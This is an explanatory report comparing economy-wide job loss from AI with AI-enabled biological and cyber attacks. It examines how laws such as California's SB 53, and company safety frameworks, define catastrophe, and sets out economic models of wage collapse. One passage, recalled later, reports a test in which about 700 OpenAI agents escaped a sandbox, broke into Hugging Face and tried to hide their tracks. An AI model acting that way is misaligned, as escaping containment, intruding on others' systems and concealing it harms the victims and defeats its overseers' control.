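# Mass unemployment from AI and AI-enabled attacks: how two kinds of catastrophe are compared

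## The two harms and how they came to be compared

Two of the very large harms that advanced artificial intelligence could cause come up often in public debate. Machines might take over so much paid work that millions of people can no longer earn a living. Or someone might use AI to make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a country's banks and power stations. People who worry about AI disagree over which is the worse prospect, and a few doubt that the two are separate.

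Both fears came up on May 16, 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". "You may have ..." Blumenthal suggested, and he called that effect "really my biggest nightmare, in the long term". The quotations are from the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

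Sam Altman had not been writing about jobs. The line opens the first of his 2015 blog posts *Machine Intelligence*, and the next sentence compares such a machine with an engineered virus that incubates slowly and kills a large share of those it infects. He thought the virus was more certain to come but unlikely to kill everyone. At the hearing he did not correct the senator's reading and answered the question about jobs, saying that the effect would be significant and hard to predict, and that the jobs that followed would be better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not yet said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

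People mocked the senator's remark all over Twitter, as Jess Whittlestone recalled two years later in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*. (Whittlestone dates the hearing to July 2023, but the exchange took place in May; the subcommittee met again on July 25.) The pairing was less odd than it sounded, because Altman had once made it himself. In *The Software Revolution*, another post from 2015, he complained that people were losing sight of two issues, the "huge-scale destruction of jobs" and the concentration of power in small groups. As an example of the second, he said that a small lab could probably already design and produce a terrible disease.

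### What the terms cover

*Technological unemployment* is the loss of work because machines can do it more cheaply or better than people. A farm hand loses work this way when his employer buys a combine harvester. Whole economies have come through such losses before. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei recalls that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. The share is now in the low single digits, and people found work first in factories and later in offices. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, does not expect AI to follow the same course.

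Amodei fears something closer to *economy-wide job loss*, meaning technological unemployment that reaches most occupations at once, so that displaced workers cannot move to other work at a living wage. He gives the example of a graduate who would have joined a bank. If AI took over only entry-level work in finance, the graduate could try consulting or law, which call for much the same general abilities. If AI also took over those fields and most other alternatives, switching occupations would no longer help. The number of occupations affected therefore matters as much as the number of jobs lost.

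*Targeted misuse* is the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to do harm, here mainly through biological weapons or cyberattacks. A hypothetical example is someone with a grudge and no training in biology who makes and releases a virus with step-by-step help from a chatbot. Hackers have already used AI to lead large-scale cyberattacks, including for state-sponsored espionage.

### A harm with an author and a harm without one

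In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. AI had no part in it, but an AI-assisted attack would be similar in that somebody decides to do it, it happens on a particular day, and investigators can count the dead afterwards. There is also an attacker to look for, though the search may take a long time. The mail bomber Theodore Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

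Suppose an insurance company buys software to process claims and stops hiring clerks. Its competitors do the same, since otherwise they would have to charge more. All of this is legal, and each manager can give a good reason for it. If thousands of firms do this, a great many people will be out of work, though no one attacked them and nothing malfunctioned. The victims would be hard to identify, since someone who would have got a clerk's job in 2028 never learns that the job would have existed. Amodei notes that governments also lack detailed and frequent data on which firms and industries are adopting AI, and he puts better measurement first among his remedies for job loss.

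Writers on AI risk once tended to sort the dangers into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Mass unemployment did not fit well into either category. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that this division leaves a great deal out. It added a third category, structure, for the damage a technology can do by changing the incentives everybody faces, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. One of its examples is labor displacement, which follows if AI makes it increasingly attractive for firms to spend on machines instead of workers.

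They also distinguish the headings by asking whether the harm would go away if one person behaved differently. Misuse would not happen if the malicious person lacked the motive or access, and an accident might not happen if the engineer were more careful. With a structural harm, the risk stays about the same because somebody else in the same position will do the same thing. If one insurer keeps its clerks out of kindness, for example, clerks in general are hardly better off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

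*Structural harm* is harm that arises from the combined effect of many lawful, ordinary decisions, with no attacker and no single accident. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a structural problem as one where "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

The difference also affects what governments can do. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) summarizes proposals that Amodei and his company made in June 2026. Amodei wants mandatory testing of AI models to catch those that pose cyber or biological risks. Anthropic proposes wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a wider safety net to address economic disruption. Testing is meant to prevent an event, while most of the economic measures are meant to soften a disruption that is assumed to be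 coming.

These categories overlap, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. They discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would look bad next to its rivals. The accident therefore had a structural cause, and misuse can have one too. Anthropic runs filters that block answers useful for making bioweapons, and on some models they account for close to 5% of running costs. Amodei worries that competing companies will drop such filters to save money. If one does and a terrorist takes advantage, the terrorist will be responsible for the attack, but competition will have made it easier.

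Not every AI cyberattack is misuse, either. ABC News, in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), described a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that escaped a closed testing environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, all to complete a test. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards to see what the models could do, but no human attacker chose the target, so the attack counts as an accident under the 2019 scheme.

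### Both harms on one list

When Amodei testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023, he sorted the risks of AI by how soon they would arrive. According to the hearing record, a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he named bias, privacy and misinformation as short-term risks, misuse as a medium-term risk, and systems that threaten humanity by themselves as a long-term risk. He did not include job losses. Blumenthal raised them, saying the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

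Two and a half years later, Amodei's own list included both harms. *The Adolescence of Technology* came out on January 26, 2026, and runs to about 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Amodei builds the essay on a thought experiment in which the reader is the national security adviser of a major state, and a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027, every one of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He then lists five things that should worry the adviser.

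1. **Autonomy.** The newcomers, meaning the AI systems themselves, might turn on everyone else. Amodei rejects the view that this is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he considers it a real risk.
2. **Misuse for destruction.** Terrorists or disturbed individuals might hire the newcomers' skills. Biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about" under this heading, with casualties potentially in the millions or more. He would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, yet sees a serious risk of a major one over a few years. Cyberattacks get a short passage, because they are much less likely to kill and because defenders have some hope of keeping up.
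3. **Misuse for seizing power.** A government or company might use AI to dominate its own people or the world. Amodei says this deserves more worry than destruction by small groups, "likely substantially more so".
4. **Economic disruption.** The newcomers might simply work, peacefully and well, and leave others with nothing to sell. He thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that the short-term shock will be "unprecedented in size".
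5. **Indirect effects.** This is a heading for whatever very fast progress might upset, from human biology to people's sense of purpose. He does not try to say how grave these effects would be.

Amodei's numbering of the five dangers is not a ranking. He attaches no probabilities to them and says he does not mean to convey certainty or even likelihood. But he does treat targeted misuse and job loss differently. He turns to the economy only after asking the reader to set the security risks aside or assume they have been solved. He wants to prevent a biological attack even at considerable cost, since it "only has to materialize once", whereas he proposes managing job loss with taxes, philanthropy and measures that buy time. He still calls the labor effects and the concentration of wealth "grave problems in their own right", and adds that they could force societies to face the other four dangers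 amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest.

Amodei also has a commercial interest, since his company, Anthropic, sells the systems he warns about. Axios expected his June proposals to revive accusations that Anthropic uses frightening scenarios as marketing, or wants strict rules that would lock in its lead. This is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, particularly his claims about what AI can already do.

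### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The two harms draw on the same ability. A model that can write a company's software can also search someone else's for weaknesses, and a model that can guide a chemist through a failed experiment could also guide someone trying to make a poison. This ability has advanced furthest in programming. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that in two years models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. METR, a research organization, had just found that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people about four hours with 50% reliability, and later models can complete much longer ones.

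In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that the most advanced AI systems pose real risks to computer security, with the financial sector and critical infrastructure among the possible targets. Amodei wrote in June that biological risks "may soon follow". Analysts who spoke to ABC News in September were divided about what comes next. Some thought a calamity likely if the industry fails to adopt adequate safeguards, while Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, said that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood warrants.

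In January, Amodei agreed with his critics that AI was probably not displacing jobs at the time. He knew of attackers who had used language models, but of none who had used them for biological attacks. Anyone who predicts either catastrophe is inferring what people will do with AI systems from what the systems can do.

### Three positions

Some people think attacks are the graver risk, and Amodei comes closest to representing this view. He told the Senate in 2023 that the misuse of AI presents "an alarming combination of imminence and severity", and in his 2026 essay he writes that a major biological attack could cause casualties in the millions or more. He also describes a more remote danger, man-made organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which in the worst case could destroy all life on earth. The view is easiest to defend if a catastrophe must involve many deaths, but not everyone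 defines it that way.

Others put job loss first. In May 2023, Blumenthal called the displacement of millions of workers "perhaps the biggest nightmare". By July he was a little more guarded, calling it "one of potentially the worst".

Whittlestone offers a third view, that mass job loss and the threat to human survival may be one problem, because people whose work no one needs could lose access to the resources that keep them alive. She concedes that this depends on debatable assumptions, including that AI will take over a large majority of economically valuable work.

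## What counts as a catastrophe

Whether mass unemployment or an AI-enabled attack counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition, and definitions vary widely. Suppose AI puts five million office workers out of work for two years, and each would have earned $50,000 a year, for a total of $500 billion in lost pay. Suppose also that a man makes a nerve agent with step-by-step advice from a chatbot and kills 60 people. Under a California law of 2025, the poisoning is catastrophic and the job losses are not. OpenAI's rules of the same year require thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so the poisoning falls far short but the job losses might qualify. The two definitions can therefore classify the same events in opposite ways, even before anyone considers how likely each event is or how much suffering it would cause.

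### Deaths, dollars and a grid

Scholars who study global disasters use a high threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković defined a global catastrophe only roughly. A pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if some part of the world escapes it, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not. They did not decide whether disasters between those sizes qualify.

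Either number is enough, so a harm could qualify without killing anybody. If 200 million workers each lose $50,000 in one year, the total loss is $10 trillion. The total is the same if 20 million workers each lose $50,000 a year for ten years. The markers include no time limit and do not require an attacker.

Lost pay is less clearly an economic loss of the kind they had in mind. When ransomware shuts a car factory for a month, nobody builds that month's cars. When software replaces a claims clerk, customers still get their claims settled, and the clerk's former pay goes to the owners as profit or to customers as cheaper insurance. National output may therefore rise even when workers' losses are disastrous. The same doubt applies to any definition of catastrophe that includes a sum of economic damage.

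*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which the harm may be several million deaths or "severe disruption to the social and political global order". Chin mentions mass unemployment only to explain the difference between first-order and second-order effects: AI causes the unemployment, which then causes political instability and the breakdown of society. Under this definition, job loss could be catastrophic because of its consequences, even if the loss of pay alone were not. Mass unemployment is not among the six catastrophic risks the paper examines, though one of the six is a gradual loss of control over AI.

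Bostrom also proposed a grid, published in 2002 and extended in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), that describes a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope is close to what this report calls *breadth*, the number of people a harm reaches, and runs from a single person through a locality and the whole world to all later generations. Severity is close to *depth*, how much each person loses, and runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and crushing. An *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is in the far corner of the grid because it is crushing for every generation to come.

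A pandemic that kills ten million people across dozens of countries is global in scope. It is not endurable for those who die, but humanity as a whole recovers, as it did from the 1918 influenza, so the pandemic counts as endurable unless it comes close to killing everyone. A cyberattack that blacks out one country's power grid for three weeks is local and, for most people there, endurable. It would count as more severe if the power stayed off long enough for food and water to run out, and as wider in scope if the power grids of many countries failed together.

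Mass unemployment is harder to place. Bostrom's example of a local, endurable harm is a recession in one country, and a bad year for clerks in Ohio would belong in the same category. Economy-wide job loss in most countries would be global. Whether it is endurable depends on whether people get their incomes back. If neither they nor their children ever do, the harm is closer to crushing and extends to later generations. The same event can therefore fall into different categories depending on how permanent one thinks it is.

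The grid has no axis for speed, motive or the number of separate incidents, so the same criteria apply to a slow, unintended harm and a terrorist attack. This is its biggest difference from the definitions that lawmakers and AI companies use.

### California's definition, clause by clause

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers of the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk" and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of such models. The law's definition of that term therefore determines what these companies have to look for. In their findings, the legislators cited dangers from "both malicious uses and malfunctions".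 Zwetsloot and Dafoe had considered those two categories too few in 2019.

The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts several conditions into one long sentence. Economy-wide job loss meets some of them.

1. **"A foreseeable and material risk."** Job loss passes. The heads of AI companies have been predicting it in public for years.
2. **The developer's model must "materially contribute" to the harm.** This is probably no obstacle for a developer whose model thousands of insurers use to process claims. It might be one where the software that replaces the clerks runs on a model too small for the law to cover.
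3. **"The death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people."** Dismissal is not an injury. Some people who lose their jobs may die earlier as a result, but a death of that kind is hard to trace to one developer's model.
4. **Or more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property".** The sum is small. Twenty thousand people on $50,000 a year would lose that much in a year. The difficulty is the word "property", which the act defines only as "tangible or intangible property". A worker does not ordinarily own next year's wages, and still less a job that no one ever offered.
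5. **"Arising from a single incident."** A thousand firms that each stop hiring over five years have not caused a single incident.
6. **The model must have done one of three things.** It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or it must have acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it must have escaped the control of its developer or user. Processing insurance claims is none of these.

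The act then excludes certain things, including information that anyone could already find elsewhere and the "lawful activity of the federal government". The second exclusion would apply if a federal agency lawfully replaced its staff with AI.

Job loss would still fall outside the definition if the single-incident condition were deleted. If a bank bought a new model and dismissed 30,000 people in one morning, that would arguably be a single incident, and the lost pay would exceed $1 billion within a year. But the bank would not have damaged anyone's property in the ordinary sense, and the model would not have done anything on the list. Legislators would also have to rewrite both of those conditions before a developer had to assess the risk of a mass dismissal.

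The list also leaves out some attacks. On a plain reading, its second item covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without human oversight, which excludes a criminal who closely supervises a frontier model as it breaks into a hospital network. Biological attacks have no such condition, and expert-level assistance from the model is enough. The Tokyo sarin attack would have qualified if a frontier model had given such help and more than 50 of the injuries were serious, though its 14 deaths are far below Bostrom and Ćirković's figure of 10 million.

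An earlier draft required harm to 100 people or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The phrase "rights in money" made the draft looser in one respect. A lawyer for dismissed workers might have tried to base a claim on it, perhaps where an employer stopped paying pensions already earned. The final wording makes even that claim harder.

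The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That list does not include "catastrophic risk", so the department has no duty to revisit that definition as evidence about jobs comes in.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislators initially used a different definition from California's, but the final law was almost the same. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which they passed in June 2025, covered "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with California's text almost word for word, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)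 reported, and legislators negotiated a handful of stricter rules back in. Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* matches California's clause for clause, so job loss falls outside it for the same reasons. New York added one sentence on economic harm, under which a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. Suppose a new model makes a software company's product worthless and its shareholders lose $5 billion. Without that sentence, the shareholders might have argued that they had lost intangible property. They would still have needed an incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack, so the sentence matters mostly when an attack also lowers a share price.

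The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act defines broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole. In practice, the code concentrates on four kinds of risk, none of which is about employment. Chin lists them as cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Three of the four would ordinarily involve an attacker or a malfunction, so systemic risk in this sense is different from structural harm.

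Chin also lists the features that informed the choice, including significant impact, high velocity, cascading effects, and damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse. Economy-wide job loss arguably has a significant impact, and its effects arguably cascade, because dismissed workers spend less and the shops they used then need fewer staff. It fits high velocity least well if it arrives over years, and people disagree about whether governments could reverse it. A regulator could have used these features to argue for a fifth category.

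### OpenAI's five criteria

Developers also write their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing its models for certain dangerous abilities, and to holding back a model that has them until safeguards are good enough. OpenAI follows an ability most closely, as a "tracked category", if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. The table applies the criteria to the two kinds of attack and to job loss. OpenAI has published no such assessment of job loss, and the judgments in the last column are open to argument.

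| Criterion | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Economy-wide job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** there is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes. A model coaches a novice through making a known agent. | Yes. A model finds and exploits flaws in critical systems. | Yes, by way of many employers' decisions. |
| **Measurable:** tests of ability closely track the potential for harm | Largely. Testers can check whether a model solves laboratory problems. | Largely. Testers can set a model to break into practice systems. | In part. Testers can measure office skills, but not whether firms will replace staff. |
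| **Severe:** thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Yes, if the agent spreads or the attacker reaches a crowd. | Yes, if power, hospitals or banks fail for long enough. | Yes, if lost pay counts as economic damage. |
| **Net new:** impossible at that scale or cost, or for that actor, with the tools of 2021 | Yes for novices. Some states could do it already. | Yes for scale and cost. Ordinary hacking is old. | Yes. Earlier software replaced some tasks in some occupations. |
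| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Yes in most cases. | Yes. People feel it at once, even if engineers can repair it. | Doubtful. The harm is gradual and some remedies exist. |

OpenAI requires tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", which is hard to achieve for job loss. Models had already become far better at programming by January 2026, when Amodei conceded that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. Biological tests have a similar gap between test scores and harm, since a model may explain a procedure perfectly to someone who then fails in the laboratory. The gap is wider for jobs because the harm also depends on what many employers, customers and governments do.

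Job loss can easily meet the severity threshold only through the dollar figure, which OpenAI has set high relative to the number of deaths. Dividing its hundreds of billions of dollars by its thousands of deaths gives roughly $100 million per death. The same calculation gives $20 million for SB 53 and $1 million for Bostrom and Ćirković. None of these figures were proposed as exchange rates, but they show how much economic damage it takes to match a given number of deaths under each definition.

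Most of the dispute is about the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable", which a harm satisfies by meeting either condition. A cyberattack that stops hospital computers qualifies because it affects patients immediately, even if technicians restore everything within days. A virus that incubates for two weeks may not be instantaneous, but it qualifies if it is already spreading and no vaccine exists. Job loss is excluded only if it is both gradual and fixable, so its classification depends on evidence about whether the damage would be permanent. People who think governments could repair the damage with taxes and wage insurance will exclude it, while those who think workers without economic value would soon lose the political power to demand such measures can argue for including it.

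OpenAI did not apply this criterion very strictly to AI self-improvement. Faster AI research does no immediate harm, but OpenAI tracks it as a "potentially irremediable" risk because research could accelerate too quickly for the company to notice new dangers and keep control. If a possible later loss of control is enough to meet the criterion, a possible permanent loss of livelihoods looks like a similar kind of claim, although the evidence for it might turn out to be weaker.

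OpenAI's definition was once broader. In December 2023, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or the severe harm or death of many people. The 2025 definition uses the same sum. The main difference is that the 2023 definition lacked the five narrowing criteria, so taken literally it covered job loss. Even then, OpenAI did not track job loss, only cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It said this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to keep looking for "unknown unknowns".

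Persuasion is the closest precedent for how OpenAI might treat job loss. The worry was that a model able to change almost anyone's mind could sway elections. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category, writing that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that the risk did not fit the criteria. It kept a ban on using its products to manipulate political views. Much the same reasoning could apply to unemployment, which no single company can solve by adjusting a model.

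Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised the revision's clearer categories and greater attention to threats such as models that copy themselves, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk, and noted that other labs deserved some of the same criticisms.

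### Company rules in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It adopts the lower legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI also keeps its other definition, which starts at thousands of deaths. The new framework covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Job loss still doesn't count under the lower threshold, because the harm must come from a single incident.

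OpenAI continued to use the older framework for its own decisions. On September 1, 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company had promised to revise the framework. The changes described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment (making systems behave as intended) and the security of research computers. They change how OpenAI guards against dangers already on its list and do not address labor markets.

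Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used similar numbers. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, but specified that an AI model must directly cause the devastation. This requirement excludes most unemployment, since it is employers who dismiss people. Amodei and the company made the same division in their June 2026 proposals, which called for testing to address attacks and economic support to address job losses.

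### The case for a narrow definition, and against it

A developer can take steps to prevent an attack. If tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer can train it to refuse, filter its answers, ban suspicious users or delay the release. Safety policies across the industry depend on this kind of testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and conditions under which a developer would halt its plans.

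It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for unemployment. A request for help with a dangerous virus is recognizable, but a request to summarize an insurance claim is harmless and is what the customer is paying for. Ten million such requests may put thousands of clerks out of work, yet there is no particular one that the model ought to refuse. A test for the danger would in effect measure how good the model is at office work. If OpenAI treated a high score as a reason to stop, it would have to withdraw its product for doing that work well.

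Legal duties also need a definite event. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. Nobody could say exactly when a developer discovered that the market for junior accountants was shrinking, so a deadline would have no clear start. New York can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a court would want to know exactly what the company had failed to report.

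These are good reasons for leaving job loss out of a testing regime, but they do not show that job loss is a smaller harm. The objection to narrow definitions is that readers will assume it is. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, yet a company could truthfully report that its new model poses no catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, in the same month that customers using the model lay off a million people. A newspaper reader who saw that the model had passed its "catastrophic risk" assessment might reasonably assume that someone had checked for the worst harms it could cause.

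OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons suggests that the concern is justified. In 2023 the company tracked nuclear and radiological threats together with biological and chemical ones. In 2025 it moved them to a lower tier for research, explaining that large physical obstacles make a bomb hard to build and that much of the subject "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The physical obstacles affect how likely a nuclear attack is, but the secrecy affects only how well OpenAI can measure the danger. It is no reason to think a nuclear explosion would be less catastrophic than a cyberattack.

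Lawmakers can require developers to address a risk even when developers lack a good test for it. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in 2025. A year later, it included harmful manipulation, much of which it had called persuasion, in the document it wrote to comply with European rules. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring how people use its models after release than on testing beforehand. Developers could monitor job loss similarly, by publishing which occupations' tasks their customers hand over to AI and how quickly. They could not block anything on that basis, but governments would have some warning.

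## Whether AI could cause economy-wide job loss

No earlier technology has put people in most occupations out of work at once, so anyone who expects this of AI has to explain why AI is different. The explanation usually has three premises.

1. **AI will do most paid tasks more cheaply than people.** Amodei writes that if recent progress continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. For the argument to work, it must also cost less than a person does.
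2. **Firms will adopt AI faster than new work for people appears.** Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, expects employers to replace staff with AI even in some jobs that people would do better, because software is always available and never asks for a raise. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He thought mass unemployment would take models quite a bit better than those of the time.
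3. **Wages or employment will then collapse in most occupations.** If they collapsed in only a few, displaced workers could move to the others.

Many economists expect AI to become very capable but doubt that wages or employment will collapse. Their doubts start from a theory of how automation affects demand for labor.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). If this were the only effect of automation, two centuries of machinery would have left almost nobody employed.

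Two other effects counter this by raising demand for workers. If software settles insurance claims cheaply, customers pay less for insurance and spend the savings on other things, some of which people make. Economists call this the productivity effect. People also gain new tasks in which they have an advantage over machines, such as interviewing a customer whose claim looks fraudulent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because the new tasks make up for some of the work people lost to machines.

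The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is. If processing a claim costs $20 with a clerk and $19 with software, the clerk loses the work and customers have one more dollar to spend. If the software costs $1, customers have $19 more to spend. Software that is barely good enough to replace people can therefore be worse for workers as a group than software that is far better than they are.

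Workers' total earnings equal national output multiplied by their share of it. Suppose output is $100 and workers get $60. If automation cuts their share from 60% to 45%, output has to grow by a third before they earn $60 again. If new tasks bring the share back up to 50%, growth of 20% is enough. Overall labor demand, and with it total earnings, falls only if displacement outweighs the combined effects of output growth and new tasks. The drop can mean lower pay, fewer jobs or both.

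History gives some reason for confidence that AI will not cause economy-wide job loss. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite half a century of automation. New kinds of work have also appeared, such as digital media marketing, which nobody did in 1950. But they do not appear at a fixed rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that US employment had grown more slowly over the three decades before their study because displacement of workers sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks appeared and productivity grew more slowly.

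AI could also take the new tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. This new occupation consists of old mental operations, such as deciding what one wants, writing a draft, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do each of these can do the new job as soon as the job exists. Farm hands replaced by the combine harvester could move to factory jobs that the harvester could not do, so the historical record is weaker evidence about a machine that can also do the new jobs.

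### How wages could collapse

Korinek and Suh ask what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform every task that people can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, from very little for adding a column of numbers to a great deal for walking over rough ground. As computers improve, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking.

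Producing finished goods requires every task, so the tasks that only people can do become more valuable as everything else becomes cheap. This raises wages at first. But workers also move into a shrinking set of human tasks, and eventually there are more workers than those tasks require. Some then have to compete directly with machines, and wages can be no higher than the cost of having a machine do the same work.

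Wages can fall steeply as automation spreads. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing about 61% of tasks, which under their formula gives a wage of about 1.40 units of output. If machines become able to do more tasks but the stock of machines stays the same, the wage falls to 1.17 at 70% of tasks and to its floor of about 0.5 at 82%. If the stock of machines doubles in the meantime, the wage at 82% is about 1.46, slightly higher than at the start, because workers have more equipment to work with. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

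| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without ever finishing | They keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
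| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, then a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The speeds in the two AGI scenarios come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, so the table doesn't indicate how likely each scenario is. It shows that wages can collapse while machines still can't do many tasks. The bout of automation is the relevant scenario if AI takes over office work and robots lag behind.

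Everyone in this model still has a job, because wages fall until employers want to hire every worker. Real labor markets have minimum wages, and people have rent to pay, so a collapse in the wages employers offer would lead partly to unemployment. It would also affect workers unequally. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, automation devalues the labor of most of the workforce while a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more.

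### Comparative advantage and the 50-cent wage

Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. He argues from comparative advantage, which means being good at something relative to the other things one could do. In his example, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals. People might likewise keep many tasks because AI is more valuable elsewhere.

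Suppose an hour of computer time costs $10, and in that hour an AI system can settle 100 insurance claims or write 10 legal memos. A person can settle 5 claims or write a tenth of a memo in an hour. The AI is 20 times as fast at claims and 100 times as fast at memos, so the person has a comparative advantage in claims, and the economy produces more if she handles some of them.

However, the AI settles a claim for 10 cents, so no insurer will pay her more than that. At five claims an hour, she makes 50 cents an hour. Claims are still her best option, since writing memos would bring in only 10 cents an hour, but a 12-hour day earns her just $6. Comparative advantage keeps her employed but does not guarantee her a living income. She might lose the job as well, since 50 cents an hour is far below the legal minimum wage.

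Barnett (2025) makes the same criticism in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that the gain is large enough for a person to buy food.

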